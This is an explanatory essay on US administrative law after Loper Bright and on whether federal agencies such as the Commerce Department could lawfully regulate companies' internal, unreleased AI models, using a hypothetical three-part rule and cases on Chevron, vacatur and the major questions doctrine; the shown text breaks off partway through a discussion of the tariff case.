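# Agency rules on internal AI development and US administrative law after Loper Bright

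## Where US agencies get their power, and why unreleased AI models are hard to reach

Federal agencies write most of the detailed rules that American businesses have to follow. The Environmental Protection Agency limits what comes out of a smokestack, and the Federal Reserve limits what a bank may charge a shop when a customer pays by debit card. Each agency can do this only because an act of Congress, called its enabling statute, gives it the power. A rule that goes further than the statute allows is unlawful, however sensible it may be.

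Companies train and use AI models that nobody outside the company ever sees, and as of December 2026 no federal statute plainly covers that activity. An agency that wanted to regulate it would have to rely on statutes that Congress wrote for other purposes, or wait for a new one. Either way, courts would ultimately decide whether the agency had the power, and since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) they no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute.

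### How an agency makes a rule

Congress delegates because it cannot debate every technical detail. Leaving the details to agencies frees members to settle the broad policy, according to the Congressional Research Service (2021). In exchange, agencies must follow a set procedure, which the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA) supplies unless the enabling statute sets a different one. Agencies issue the vast majority of their rules through the APA's "informal" process, also called notice and comment, according to Garvey's *A Brief Overview of Rulemaking and Judicial Review* (2017).

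The agency first publishes a proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. The Administrative Procedure Act, reproduced in LSU Law's *Federal Administrative Procedure Act*, requires the notice to refer to the legal authority for the proposal, so the agency must commit early to a particular statute. Anyone may then send in comments. The agency considers them, answers the important ones, and publishes a final rule with an explanation of its basis. This often takes more than a year. Undoing a rule is slow too. The *Regulatory Process Summary* (2025), from Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program (EELP), notes that an agency must generally use the same procedure to amend or repeal a rule as it used to issue it.

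Agencies do not always have to take public comment before issuing a rule. The APA's rulemaking section, as published by the National Archives, does not apply to rules that involve "a military or foreign affairs function", and an agency may skip the comment period if it can show good cause. Congress can also exempt a whole program from the APA, as it did with most of the export-control system. An agency worried about AI and national security would be tempted to use these exceptions, but it would lose the information that comments provide, which it may later need in court.

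### What happens when someone sues

Section 706 of the APA directs judges to "hold unlawful and set aside" a rule if the agency lacked authority under its statute, if it skipped a required step, or if the rule violates the Constitution. Judges must also set aside a rule that is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion", which usually means that the agency ignored an important part of the problem or failed to connect its evidence to its choice.

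The agency can fix some of these defects itself. If it skipped the comment period, it can hold one, and if it explained the rule badly, it can issue much the same rule again with a better explanation. But if Congress never gave it the power to make the rule, only a new statute can fix the problem.

In 2021 three federal departments issued a rule on surprise medical bills without first taking comments. The statute tied a key figure to the median contract rate for a service "provided by a provider". The rule required insurers to count every rate in their contracts, including rates for services that the doctor never performed. For example, an obstetrician who does not deliver babies may still have a delivery fee in her contract, and a very low one, because she had no reason to negotiate it. In August 2026 the full Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi,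 held in *Texas Medical Association v. HHS* (2026) that the rule contradicted the statute on this point. The departments objected that nobody could practicably work out which services a doctor provides. The judges answered that this was a fair question, and that the departments could have settled it by asking for comments.

Two other points in the decision would matter to an AI rule. The court upheld a separate part of the same rule, on one-off agreements with air ambulances, so a rule can lose some provisions and keep others. It also repeated the old principle that an agency may not make a rule on one basis and defend it on another. If Commerce based an AI rule on the wrong statute, its lawyers probably could not save it by citing a better one during the lawsuit.

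To bring such a case, a plaintiff needs standing, meaning a concrete injury that the rule causes and that a court could remedy. A company subject to the rule almost automatically has standing, because compliance costs money. A member of the public who thinks the rule is too weak will find standing much harder to show, because a general worry about dangerous AI is not a concrete injury. The agency's action must also be final. Under the Supreme Court's test in *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), as EELP summarizes it, an action is final when the agency has finished deciding and rights or obligations follow from the decision. A proposed rule does not meet this test. Since *Abbott Laboratories v. Gardner* (1967), courts have heard challenges from companies that have not yet broken a final rule, when the rule forces them to choose between expensive compliance now and penalties later.

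If the challenger wins, the usual remedy is vacatur, in which the court nullifies the rule and the agency can no longer enforce it against anyone. Federal courts have probably vacated tens of thousands of agency actions since 1946, according to the Congressional Research Service's *"Set Aside" and Vacatur Under the Administrative Procedure Act* (2025). Vacatur is easier to get than an injunction, which orders particular people to do something or stop doing it. The challenger only has to show that the rule is unlawful, while a permanent injunction also requires, among other things, a harm that money cannot cure. Under section 705 of the APA, a court can also postpone a rule's effective date during the case if necessary to prevent irreparable injury. With AI, postponement alone might settle the matter in practice, since a year's delay now spans several generations of models.

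Vacatur may not survive in this form. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court cut back injunctions that protect people outside the lawsuit, and a footnote left open whether the APA authorizes vacatur, as the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, Notice & Comment, notes. Some lower courts have since held that *CASA* does not affect relief under the APA, including the one described in Crowell & Moring's *Another Court Rules CASA Does Not Limit Universal Relief* (2026). The Fifth Circuit called vacatur the default remedy and rejected any "too-big-to-vacate principle". Judge James Ho followed this as the court's existing precedent but doubted that the precedent was right. In his view, universal vacatur has the same fault as the injunctions in *CASA*, because a challenger needs to win only once while the government has to win everywhere.

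On October 14, 2026, the government asked the Supreme Court to take the case and decide whether the APA permits universal vacatur. Supreme Court Report, an unofficial docket-tracking site, estimated a 76% chance that the Court would agree to hear it (*Department of Health and Human Services, et al. v. Texas Medical Association*, 2026).

A rule's age also protects it less than it once did. Plaintiffs have six years to sue the federal government, and most courts used to count from the day the rule became final. In *Corner Post v. Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System* (2024), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that the clock starts when the rule injures the particular plaintiff, as the Congressional Research Service's *Corner Post and the Statute of Limitations for Administrative Procedure Act Claims* (2024) reports. The plaintiff, a truck stop, argued that the Federal Reserve's limits on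 debit-card fees were too generous to banks. According to Crowell & Moring's *The Supreme Court's Double Hammer to Agencies* (2024), the Board issued its rule in 2011, the truck stop opened in 2018, and it joined the lawsuit in 2021. Under the old approach, the deadline would have passed before the truck stop opened.

### Why it matters that only a few companies are involved

Much of this law developed around rules that bind whole industries. A rule on the most capable AI models might bind only half a dozen companies, all of which can afford very good lawyers.

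Even if the government persuades the Supreme Court to end universal vacatur, in which a court sets aside a rule for everyone, an AI rule would gain much less protection from the change than a banking rule would. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of a single bank that defeats a capital requirement covering all banks. If courts could grant relief only to the parties before them, the agency would have to exempt that bank but could still enforce the rule against all the others, so the rule would lose little of its effect. If one of six AI developers won the same relief, the rule would lose a large part of its effect. The other five would also have strong reason to file the same suit promptly, since they would still have duties that a competitor no longer had.

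Party-only relief would most hurt the people a rule is supposed to benefit. An order telling the Federal Reserve not to apply its fee limits to a truck stop would have been useless, because the limits apply to banks. Justice Kavanaugh pointed out in his *Corner Post* concurrence that without vacatur, such plaintiffs would effectively have no remedy. Anyone outside the AI companies who managed to establish standing and wanted a court to throw out a rule as too lax would have the same problem.

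*Corner Post* also makes it harder for an agency to settle matters by reaching agreement with existing companies. Suppose Commerce issues a rule in 2027 and every existing developer accepts it, perhaps because they all helped draft it. A company founded in 2034 could still challenge the rule within six years of first becoming subject to it. The company might well lose if a court had already upheld the rule, since Crowell & Moring note that such a ruling remains at least persuasive, but there would be no such ruling if nobody had sued before.

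### Why a model that stays in-house is hard to reach

Internal AI development means training, testing and using AI models inside a company, before releasing them or without ever releasing them. It includes using the models to do AI research. For example, a company might finish training a model in the spring and use it all summer to write code and run experiments for its successor. The company might not release the first model until the autumn, or might release only the successor.

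Federal regulatory statutes mostly apply when a company's products or conduct affect people outside it. The Consumer Product Safety Act covers goods that reach consumers. The Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive practices, but a deceptive statement has to be likely to mislead consumers, and an unfair practice has to cause them substantial injury. A developer that publishes a safety policy and then ignores it in its own laboratory may have deceived the public, but the Commission has little basis for a case against a developer that publishes nothing.

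Export controls come closer to reaching unreleased models. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers US controls on technology with both civilian and military uses. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* explains that BIS regulations define "export" so broadly that showing a controlled item to a foreign national inside the United States can count. A laboratory with foreign engineers could therefore export a model that never leaves the building. The controls generally don't cover software that a company publishes for everyone, so they fit a secret model better than an open one. But if only US citizens and permanent residents use the model, on servers in the United States, it is hard to identify any export.

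The main exception to the pattern is the Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA). Section 705 lets the President collect information from industry "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", even from companies that have not sold or shipped anything. BIS has mostly used this power for one-time surveys of defense-related industries. It had last assessed the AI sector in 1994 when President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI relied on the DPA to demand continuing reports from developers. Section 705 covers only the collection of information, so it does not let an agency require tests of a model or ban its use. Congress also has to keep renewing the power, and the 2019 renewal ran only to September 2025, so a new rule under section 705 would depend on a renewal being in force.

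The Institute for Law & AI reviewed eleven groups of existing government authorities, deliberately including far-fetched ones, and concluded that they could not support a full system for tracking and licensing the hardware, creation and spread of advanced models. The boldest possibility it found was under Title I of the DPA, which on its face lets the President allocate materials and facilities for national defense. In theory, BIS could use that power to reserve scarce chips for companies that met its licensing conditions. The Institute called such a use unprecedentedly aggressive and unlikely, and no administration has used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War.

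Congress has not filled the gap since then. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by ARI, an advocacy group that wants binding federal standards, states that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on advanced AI, but several federal bills were still pending as of December 2026. By ARI's account, the Trump administration still acted in June 2026, when it effectively restricted the deployment of Anthropic's most capable models and asked OpenAI to hold back a release. As described, both steps concerned the release of models to users, which internal AI development does not involve.

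### An example rule

Whether an agency could regulate internal AI development depends a good deal on what it tries to require, so it helps to have a definite rule to test. Suppose that the Commerce Department issues the following, after notice and comment, for developers of the most capable models:

> Part A. A developer shall report its training runs and its internal uses of the resulting models to the Department.
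>
> Part B. Before using a model internally, a developer shall test it for dangerous capabilities and secure it against theft and misuse.
>
> Part C. A developer shall not use a model to automate AI research until the Department approves that use.

The rule is hypothetical, although Part A resembles a reporting requirement that BIS proposed in 2024. The burden rises steeply with each part, from Part A, which only requires a company to report to the government, to Part C, which requires it to stop and wait for permission. No part depends on a sale, an export or a public statement.

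A developer that sued over this rule could challenge Commerce's authority in three ways. First, it could argue that the enabling statute does not authorize part of the rule. After *Loper Bright*, judges would decide for themselves whether the best reading of the statute gives Commerce the power to impose each part. Second, if Commerce claimed an extraordinary power in any part, the developer could invoke the major questions doctrine, which would require Commerce to point to clear authorization from Congress. Third, even if the statute authorized the rule, the developer could argue under the nondelegation doctrine that Congress had given away its lawmaking power without an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency.

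## How courts read agency statutes after Loper Bright

If a developer argued that Commerce had no authority to issue the example rule, the case would probably depend on the meaning of a few words in the enabling statute. Suppose Congress had authorized the department to collect reports on "frontier models". Commerce would say that the phrase covers a model that never leaves the company, and the developer would disagree. Before *Loper Bright*, a judge who found the phrase ambiguous had to accept any reasonable reading the agency offered, which gave the agency a large advantage. Congress can still expressly let an agency decide what a term covers, and much now depends on whether it has done so.

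### Chevron's two steps

The advantage came from *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984). The Clean Air Act required a permit for building or modifying a "stationary source" of air pollution. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) let states count a whole plant as one source, so a company could increase one machine's emissions without a permit if it offset the increase elsewhere in the plant. A stricter reading that counted each machine separately would also have been reasonable.

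The Court upheld the EPA using a two-step test, which *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) describes. At step one, a judge used the ordinary tools of interpretation to ask whether Congress had directly addressed the precise question. If it had, the judge applied Congress's answer, whatever the agency's view. If the statute was silent or ambiguous on the point, the judge moved to step two and had to accept the agency's reading if it was permissible, even if the judge would have preferred another.

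The Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024) lists some assumptions behind the *Chevron* test. Courts presumed that when Congress left a statute ambiguous, it had delegated the question to the agency. They also assumed that agencies knew more than judges about the statutes they administered, and had a better claim to make policy because they were politically accountable.

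*Chevron* also let an agency change its reading of a statute. Justice Gorsuch gave the example of broadband at the *Relentless v Department of Commerce oral arguments* (2024), the companion case to *Loper Bright*. The Supreme Court had accepted the Bush administration's reading of the statute. The next administration proposed the opposite, the one after that moved most of the way back, and by January 2024 a fourth was considering another reversal. An agency could also adopt a reading that a court had rejected, unless the court had held that the statute was unambiguous.

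Lower courts routinely used the *Chevron* test. Justice Kagan, dissenting in *Loper Bright*, cited a count of more than 18,000 federal decisions that mention *Chevron*. The Supreme Court, however, had not deferred to an agency under the test since 2016.

### The best reading

*Loper Bright* and its companion concerned a rule that made the owners of fishing boats pay for the monitors on board. Six justices used the cases to overrule *Chevron*. They relied on section 706 of the APA, under which the reviewing court decides "all relevant questions of law". The same section requires judges to defer to an agency's policy choices and findings of fact, but it does not require deference on questions of law. The majority took that omission as a sign that courts should not defer on those questions.

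Under Loper Bright, a court must find the best reading of a disputed statute for itself. The majority reasoned that judges already do this in cases that involve no agency, where they assume that even an ambiguous statute has a right answer. An agency's involvement does not change what the words mean. The Supreme Court wrote that "if it is not the best, it is not permissible", so courts must now reject an agency's reading that is reasonable but not the best.

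Once the Supreme Court has settled what a statute means, an agency cannot adopt a new interpretation, and only Congress can change the result by amending the statute. This is awkward for regulators of a technology that changes as quickly as AI. The majority also held that a statute's meaning is fixed when Congress enacts it. An old word can still cover a new thing, as "vehicle" covers an electric car, but Commerce would have to persuade a judge that words Congress chose in 1950 or 2018 are best read to include what a laboratory does with an unreleased model. *What Might the End of Chevron Deference Mean for AI Governance?* (Bullock, 2024) expected the loss of *Chevron* to matter most where an agency uses an old statute to regulate something its drafters could not have foreseen. Such statutes are full of gaps when agencies apply them to new technology, and *Chevron* had let agencies fill those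 gaps.

Under *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944), judges may still give weight to an agency's reading of a statute, depending on how thoroughly the agency considered the question, how good its reasoning is and whether it has been consistent. The majority in *Loper Bright* added that a reading may be especially useful if the agency adopted it at about the time Congress passed the statute and has kept to it since, or if it rests on facts within the agency's expertise. Lawyers call this *Skidmore* respect. Unlike *Chevron* deference, it gives no weight to a reading that fails to persuade the judge.

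Commerce would have a mixed record on these points. If it announced in 2027 that a statute from 1950 covers AI research inside a company, the reading would not be contemporaneous, and a developer would ask why the department had not asserted this power earlier. But Commerce might know far more than a judge about how developers train and use their models. That knowledge could help if the case depended on whether some in-house use resembles an activity that the statute names.

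According to the majority, older decisions that upheld agency actions under *Chevron* remain good law, and a challenger cannot get one overruled merely by showing that the court relied on *Chevron*. Kagan doubted that this assurance would offer much protection, since a court that wants to overrule an old case can usually find some other fault with it. She also noted that no precedent protects agency readings that were never challenged. The assurance would probably matter little for an AI rule, because it protects the specific agency actions that courts have already upheld, and a rule on unreleased models would be a new action.

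### Justice Kagan's AI bill

Kagan had used AI as her example at the Supreme Court argument five months earlier. She guessed that it would be the subject of the next big piece of legislation, and asked Roman Martinez, the lawyer for the fishing company, to imagine an AI bill with all kinds of delegations to a new or existing agency. Because of the nature of the subject, she said, Congress would still in effect leave many gaps that no express delegation covered. She asked whether Congress would want a court or an agency to fill them.

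Justice Kagan's dissent argued that the agency should decide what an unclear statute means. One of her examples was a statute under which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates "biological products", including any "protein". She did not know many judges who would feel confident deciding when an alpha amino acid polymer counts as a protein, but thought the FDA probably had scores of scientists who could. Near the end she asked what rules would "constrain the development of A.I.", and predicted that courts would play a commanding role in that and every other field of federal regulation.

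The majority replied that judges have always interpreted technical statutes, with the parties and the agency explaining the subject to them. If Congress wants an agency to make a choice, it can delegate that choice.

That is a fair answer for questions Congress anticipates, but Kagan's hypothetical was about questions it doesn't anticipate, and AI seems likely to raise many of those. A Congress thinking of chatbots might easily write a statute about models and their users without considering a model used only by the company that built it. Under *Chevron*, the agency could have decided, within reason, whether the statute covered such a model. Now a court will decide, and if it rules that the statute does not, the agency will have to wait for Congress to act.

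### The electric motor case

Writing for the Institute for Law & AI about a month before *Loper Bright*, Bullock used a dispute over electric motors to show how the question before courts would change. In the Fourth Circuit's *National Electrical Manufacturers Association v. United States Department of Energy* (2011), the association challenged efficiency standards for "small electric motors" that covered motors from a quarter of a horsepower to 3 horsepower. It argued that motors above 1 horsepower, and some weaker ones, were not small.

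Congress had defined a small electric motor as a "NEMA general purpose" motor of a certain electrical type (NEMA is the association's acronym), with a frame in a certain range of sizes under a standards manual that the association published in 1987. The definition set no limit on power. The association argued that the manual supplied one, because its performance tables classed the stronger motors as "medium". The department answered that Congress had not adopted that part of the manual. It had also found manufacturers' catalogs that advertised motors of up to 3 horsepower, in the small frames, as general purpose.

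Two of the three judges sided with the department. They observed that Congress had mentioned the manual only in the clause about frame sizes. Elsewhere in the same act, it had set an express range of 1 to 200 horsepower for a different group of motors, so they reasoned that it knew how to limit power when it wanted to. The judges considered only whether the department's reading fell within the "range of permissible interpretations", without holding that it was the best one. To win, the association had to show that the definition unambiguously contained its horsepower limit, and it could not.

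After *Loper Bright*, the association would only have to show that its reading was better than the department's. The department might well win anyway, because most of what the Fourth Circuit said about grammar and structure suggests that the department's reading was correct, not merely allowable. But the association's evidence would count for more than it did in 2011. A House committee report had described the provision as covering motors of less than one horsepower. The court declined to treat one sentence in a committee report as proof of an unambiguous limit, but a judge weighing two plausible readings might give it some weight, if that judge consults committee reports at all. Bullock thought lawsuits like this one would probably succeed more often without *Chevron*.

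The department accepted that if this definition excluded the stronger motors, the whole rule would have to be set aside, because its calculation that standards were worthwhile had included those motors. Commerce could face the same problem if it justified a reporting rule by the combined value of information about released and unreleased models. If a court then held that the statute covered only released models, Commerce might have to start again.

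In the 2011 case, environmental groups wanted the department to regulate enclosed motors, which counted as general purpose only under later editions of the manual. The majority declined to decide whether the 1987 edition controlled that phrase, partly because a firm answer might have prevented the department from adopting a different reading later. A court today could still leave the question for another case, but not for that reason, because under *Loper Bright* the definition's meaning was fixed when Congress enacted it in 1992.

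### When Congress gives the agency a choice

*Loper Bright* left agencies one large area of freedom, called delegated discretion. It exists when the best reading of a statute is that Congress gave the agency a choice. The judge then has to determine the limits of that choice and check that the agency stayed within them and gave sensible reasons, but does not ask whether the agency picked the best option. An agency with this discretion is in much the same position as one that had reached step two of *Chevron*.

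At the oral argument, Martinez gave the example of a statute that lets an agency pick red, blue or green. The agency chooses among the three, but a court decides whether pink counts as red, because that is a legal question.

The majority described three ways Congress gives agencies this kind of choice. The first is to authorize an agency to define a term. Federal wage law exempts some workers who provide companionship to old or infirm people, and leaves the Secretary of Labor to define the exemption's terms by regulation. Another statute requires notice to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission of any defect that could create a "substantial safety hazard", as the Commission defines that phrase. Part A of the example rule would need a statute quite similar in form to this one, which combines a duty to report with a term the agency defines.

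Congress can also empower an agency to "fill up the details" of a statutory scheme. The phrase comes from an 1825 decision, and the majority gave no modern example. Finally, Congress can use a flexible word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". For example, it directed the EPA to regulate certain power plants if the agency found regulation "appropriate and necessary", which calls for judgment. In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), however, the Court ruled against the EPA under that phrase because the agency had refused to consider cost when it decided whether to regulate.

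It is unclear how far these categories extend. Many statutory words are vague without being flexible in the way "appropriate" is. Kagan's dissent mentions the Endangered Species Act, which protects a "distinct" population of a species. The Fish and Wildlife Service had to decide whether Washington State's gray squirrels were distinct because they lived apart from other western gray squirrels, despite having much the same genes. That decision takes judgment, but "distinct" describes the squirrels, whereas "appropriate" describes what the agency thinks it should do. "Frontier" looks more like "distinct". A developer would argue that Congress used it to describe a kind of model, and that a court can work out which kind.

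### Which grants of power count

In *Harmonizing Delegation and Deference After Loper Bright*, law professors Hickman and Wildermuth offer a way to decide when an agency has this discretion. They would start with the sentence that authorizes the agency to make rules, before looking at the disputed term. They sort these sentences into three groups.

A specific delegation identifies the subject of the rules. The tax code, for example, instructs the Treasury to write rules for affiliated companies that file a single return. Within that subject, the Treasury has enormous latitude and can even apply rules that differ from those for companies that file separately. A committee of the New York State Bar Association counted 550 specific delegations in the tax code alone.

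A general delegation, which some scholars call a housekeeping provision, lets an agency make whatever rules it needs to carry out a statute. It usually appears among the statute's administrative provisions and doesn't specify a subject for the rules. The Clean Water Act, for example, authorizes the head of the EPA to prescribe the regulations "necessary to carry out his functions" under the act.

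A hybrid delegation puts the same kind of general wording in a provision on a specific subject. For example, one section of the tax code lets a company that buys another company's shares treat the purchase as a purchase of assets. The section ends by directing the Treasury to issue regulations necessary or appropriate for its purposes. Although this wording is broad, its placement limits it to the subject of that section.

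Hickman and Wildermuth argue that courts should review rules under specific and hybrid delegations only for reasoned decision-making. For rules under a general delegation, they think courts should use their own judgment, perhaps with *Skidmore* respect. General delegations mostly deal with ambiguities that Congress did not anticipate. On this view, an agency that uses one is interpreting the statute, which is now the courts' job.

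The Court's remark about filling up details is the main difficulty for this scheme. Those words could describe almost any general delegation. If that were enough to give an agency discretion, agencies would have it over most of the statutes they administer. *Chevron* typically applied where Congress had given an agency general authority to make binding rules, so *Loper Bright* would have restored most of what it overruled. It is hard to believe the majority intended this, so Hickman and Wildermuth are probably right about general delegations. But they acknowledge that the Court did not use their categories, and other scholars disagree with them. Some think courts can relabel many or even all of the old *Chevron* cases as delegation cases.

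At least one court has read general delegations more narrowly than Hickman and Wildermuth propose. In *Ryan LLC v. FTC* (2024), a federal judge in Texas set aside the Federal Trade Commission's ban on noncompete agreements, holding that the general delegation behind the rule did not authorize any binding substantive rules.

A narrower view would recognize discretion only where Congress expressly authorizes an agency to define a named term. This would be easy to apply, and it fits the majority's position that an ambiguity is not a delegation. But it does not fit the majority's use of "appropriate" and "reasonable" as examples of words that leave an agency some flexibility. The Court also kept the broader distinction in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), where, as Hickman and Wildermuth note, it again separated interpretations of statutes, which judges review afresh,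 from exercises of discretion, which they review for reasonableness. Still, an express power to define a term is the only form of delegation that would satisfy all of these views.

### How agencies have done in court

*Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts* (Goodwin and Holm, 2026) is a study for the Center for Progressive Reform, a group that favors strong regulation. Goodwin and Holm found 91 lower-court cases from the first 14 months after the decision that substantively engaged with some part of the *Loper Bright* framework. Agencies won 52 of them, or 57%. A win means that the court agreed with the agency's reading of the statute, though a few of the rules involved still failed for other reasons.

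The rate varied enormously with what the court found, as these figures from Goodwin and Holm show.

| What the court found | Cases | Agency wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| An earlier precedent settled the meaning | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| The statute gave the agency discretion | 18 | 16 | 89% |
| The text was ambiguous, and the court chose the best reading | 49 | 27 | 55% |
| The text was unambiguous | 19 | 4 | 21% |
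| All cases | 91 | 52 | 57% |

(The study prints 19% for the unambiguous cases, but 4 out of 19 is 21%.)

In principle, whether a statute is ambiguous should no longer matter much, because the court has to find the best reading either way. Many judges evidently still start by asking whether the text is ambiguous, as they did under *Chevron*. For ambiguous and unambiguous text combined, agencies won 31 (46%) of the 68 cases in which no precedent settled the matter and the court found that the agency had no discretion.

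*Skidmore* respect made no visible difference to how often agencies won. Courts considered at least one *Skidmore* factor in 15 of the 49 cases about ambiguous text, and agencies won eight of those 15 (53%), compared with 19 of the other 34 (56%). In a few cases, the court used the factors against the agency, for example because the agency had departed from its own past practice. An agency that claimed a new power over AI under an old statute would be open to the same criticism.

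Goodwin and Holm cite a 2017 study by law professors Kent Barnett and Christopher Walker, which found that agencies won 77.4% of the cases in which courts applied *Chevron*. That figure and the newer 57% describe different sets of cases, so they are not directly comparable. *Chevron* applied only if certain requirements were met, such as a proper rulemaking procedure, so the cases decided under it had already passed some tests that favored the agency. The 91 newer cases include any in which the court engaged with part of the new framework.

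The law also affects which lawsuits people bring. After *Chevron* ended, companies had reason to bring challenges they would earlier have thought hopeless, and agencies had reason to abandon rules they no longer expected to defend successfully. More speculative challenges would tend to raise the agencies' win rate, as would the loss of the weakest rules. But challengers may have first targeted the rules that depended most on *Chevron*, which would lower the win rate. Agencies have probably lost some ground, but these two percentages don't show how much.

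The figure of 16 wins in 18 also needs care, because judges decide whether a statute gives discretion during the case itself, often after hearing what the agency did with it. A judge who thinks the agency behaved sensibly may be more willing to find that Congress gave it discretion. The majority in *Loper Bright* made a related objection to a study of *Chevron* that Kagan had cited. It observed that judges who reached step two tended to agree that the agency won because step two was supposed to favor agencies. The sample is also small, and if two of the wins had been losses, the rate would have been 78%.

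Goodwin and Holm advise agencies to argue that a disputed term is ambiguous or gives them discretion, since agencies do better in those categories. This may help a little, but the court decides which category applies, based on what Congress wrote. Goodwin and Holm list several terms, including "offense" and "crime of child abuse", that they thought courts could have read as giving discretion but did not.

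### Two versions of one statute

The example rule shows how much can depend on a few words. Suppose that Congress passes a short reporting statute, and consider two ways of writing it:

A statute could say, "The Secretary of Commerce may require the developer of a frontier model to report on its training and use." A second version could add "as the Secretary defines that term by regulation" after "frontier model."

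Commerce then issues Part A and applies it to two kinds of model. One is a very large general model that the company has not released. The other is a much smaller model that the company trained only to run AI experiments, which it does extremely well.

Under Version 1, a court would have to decide for itself what "frontier model" means. Commerce would have a good argument that the term covers the large model, because "frontier" suggests the most advanced models in existence, and a company's most advanced model may well be one it has not yet released. If the statute's findings and other provisions were all about consumers, the developer could argue that Congress meant only models that reach them. Commerce would probably win.

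Commerce would have more trouble with the small model. The developer would say that a frontier model is one of the most capable models overall, and that a narrow research tool doesn't qualify, however good it is. Commerce could answer that the small model is at the frontier of the ability that matters most. Both readings are reasonable, so Commerce would very likely have won under *Chevron*. Now the court must pick one, and the developer's seems closer to how people use the phrase "frontier model". If the court agreed, Part A could not cover the small model, even if Commerce had excellent reasons to want information about it.

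Under Version 2, the same rule would probably survive. Bullock gives a nearly identical example, a law that lets Commerce exercise discretion in defining "frontier model", and observes that both conservative and liberal jurists accept that Congress can confer such discretion. A court would ask whether the definition stayed within the limits of Commerce's power and whether the department had explained it properly. A definition that included highly capable research models would be well within those limits, but one that included any company's payroll software would exceed them, just as choosing yellow would exceed the agency's power in Martinez's example.

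Version 2 would also let Commerce update its definition as the technology changes. If developers got the same capabilities from smaller models, the department could propose a new definition, take comments and adopt it. It would have to explain the change, but not show that the new definition was the only correct meaning of the phrase. Under Version 1, a court's interpretation would stand until Congress amended the statute.

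Adding a general delegation to Version 1 might not help Commerce. If the act let the Secretary issue any regulations necessary to carry it out, Commerce could claim that defining "frontier model" was one of the details it had to fill in. On Hickman and Wildermuth's account, the court would still decide for itself what the term means.

Even Version 2 gives Commerce discretion over only one term, "frontier model". If Congress had limited the reports to models that a developer "deploys", the dispute would be about whether using a model in the company's own laboratory counts as deploying it, and the power to define "frontier model" would not settle that. Part B and Part C would also need their own authority in the statute, and a court might demand unusually clear authority for Part C under the major questions doctrine.

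## What triggers the major questions doctrine and what it demands

An agency usually wins a dispute about its power if its reading of the statute is the best one. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims an extraordinary power must also point to "clear congressional authorization" for it. General wording that would support a smaller power may not be enough.

Justice Kavanaugh described the typical major questions case in his dissent from the Supreme Court's decision in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), which ended the tariffs that President Trump had imposed under an emergency statute. An official relies on a broadly worded statute to take a specific action with major economic and political consequences. The statute does not mention that action, but its broad words would ordinarily cover it. If they would not, the official would lose without the doctrine, so on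 this account the doctrine changes the result only in cases that the government would otherwise win.

A court must decide whether the power an agency claims is extraordinary enough to trigger the doctrine and, if so, whether Congress clearly authorized it. The justices disagree about how to answer both questions. They also disagree about whether the doctrine applies to foreign affairs, which matters for AI because officials often defend AI rules as national security measures.

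### The cases before the tariffs

In *FDA v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp.* (2000), the FDA tried to regulate tobacco products under its power over "drugs". Congress had defined drugs to include non-food products meant to affect "any function of the body", and nicotine seems to fit that definition. The Court still ruled against the agency, partly because for decades no one had read the statute to cover tobacco.

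During the COVID-19 pandemic, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention stopped landlords across the country from evicting tenants. It relied on its power to issue regulations "necessary to prevent" the spread of communicable diseases. The Court ruled against the agency in *Alabama Association of Realtors v. HHS* (2021), a case with nearly $50 billion at stake.

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), whose statute concerns "safe and healthful working conditions", imposed a vaccine mandate on 84 million Americans. The Court blocked the mandate in *National Federation of Independent Business v. OSHA* (2022), reasoning that its breadth and lack of precedent were telling signs that OSHA had exceeded its authority.

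A Supreme Court majority first called this line of reasoning the major questions doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). The Clean Air Act required the EPA to determine the "best system of emission reduction" for power plants, and the agency chose a system that would have moved the whole country away from coal. The Court held that those words did not clearly authorize such a change.

The Secretary of Education had power to "waive or modify" the rules on student aid during a national emergency, and he invoked it to cancel $430 billion in student debt. In *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), the Court held that the power did not extend that far.

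A very large rule can still survive a challenge. On the day it blocked OSHA's mandate, the Court let another vaccine mandate take effect in *Biden v. Missouri* (2022). That rule required hospitals and other facilities funded by Medicare or Medicaid to have their staff vaccinated. The statute allowed the Secretary of Health and Human Services to set conditions that he found "necessary in the interest of the health and safety" of patients. The rule covered millions of workers and went further than earlier conditions had. But the department had long told hospitals how to control infections, and five justices thought the mandate continued that work.

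The agencies that lost were mostly claiming a power that nobody had found in the statute before. The power would have greatly enlarged their role, and the economic or political stakes were very high. Because these features appeared together, the cases do not show whether a court would apply the doctrine if one were missing. *Biden v. Missouri* suggests that the agency's usual role matters a great deal, since the agency prevailed there even though its rule was large and, in its details, new.

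### The tariff decision

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 applies once the president declares an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes mainly from abroad. It then gives him various powers over foreign property, including the power to "regulate" its "importation".

In 2025, President Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, and used IEEPA to impose tariffs of at least 10% on goods from every trading partner. He changed the rates at will, raising the trade-deficit tariff on Chinese goods from 34% to 84% and then to 125% in about a week. The government collected more than $200 billion from importers while the tariffs were in force, according to law professor Ronald Levin in The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine*. Small businesses and twelve states sued.

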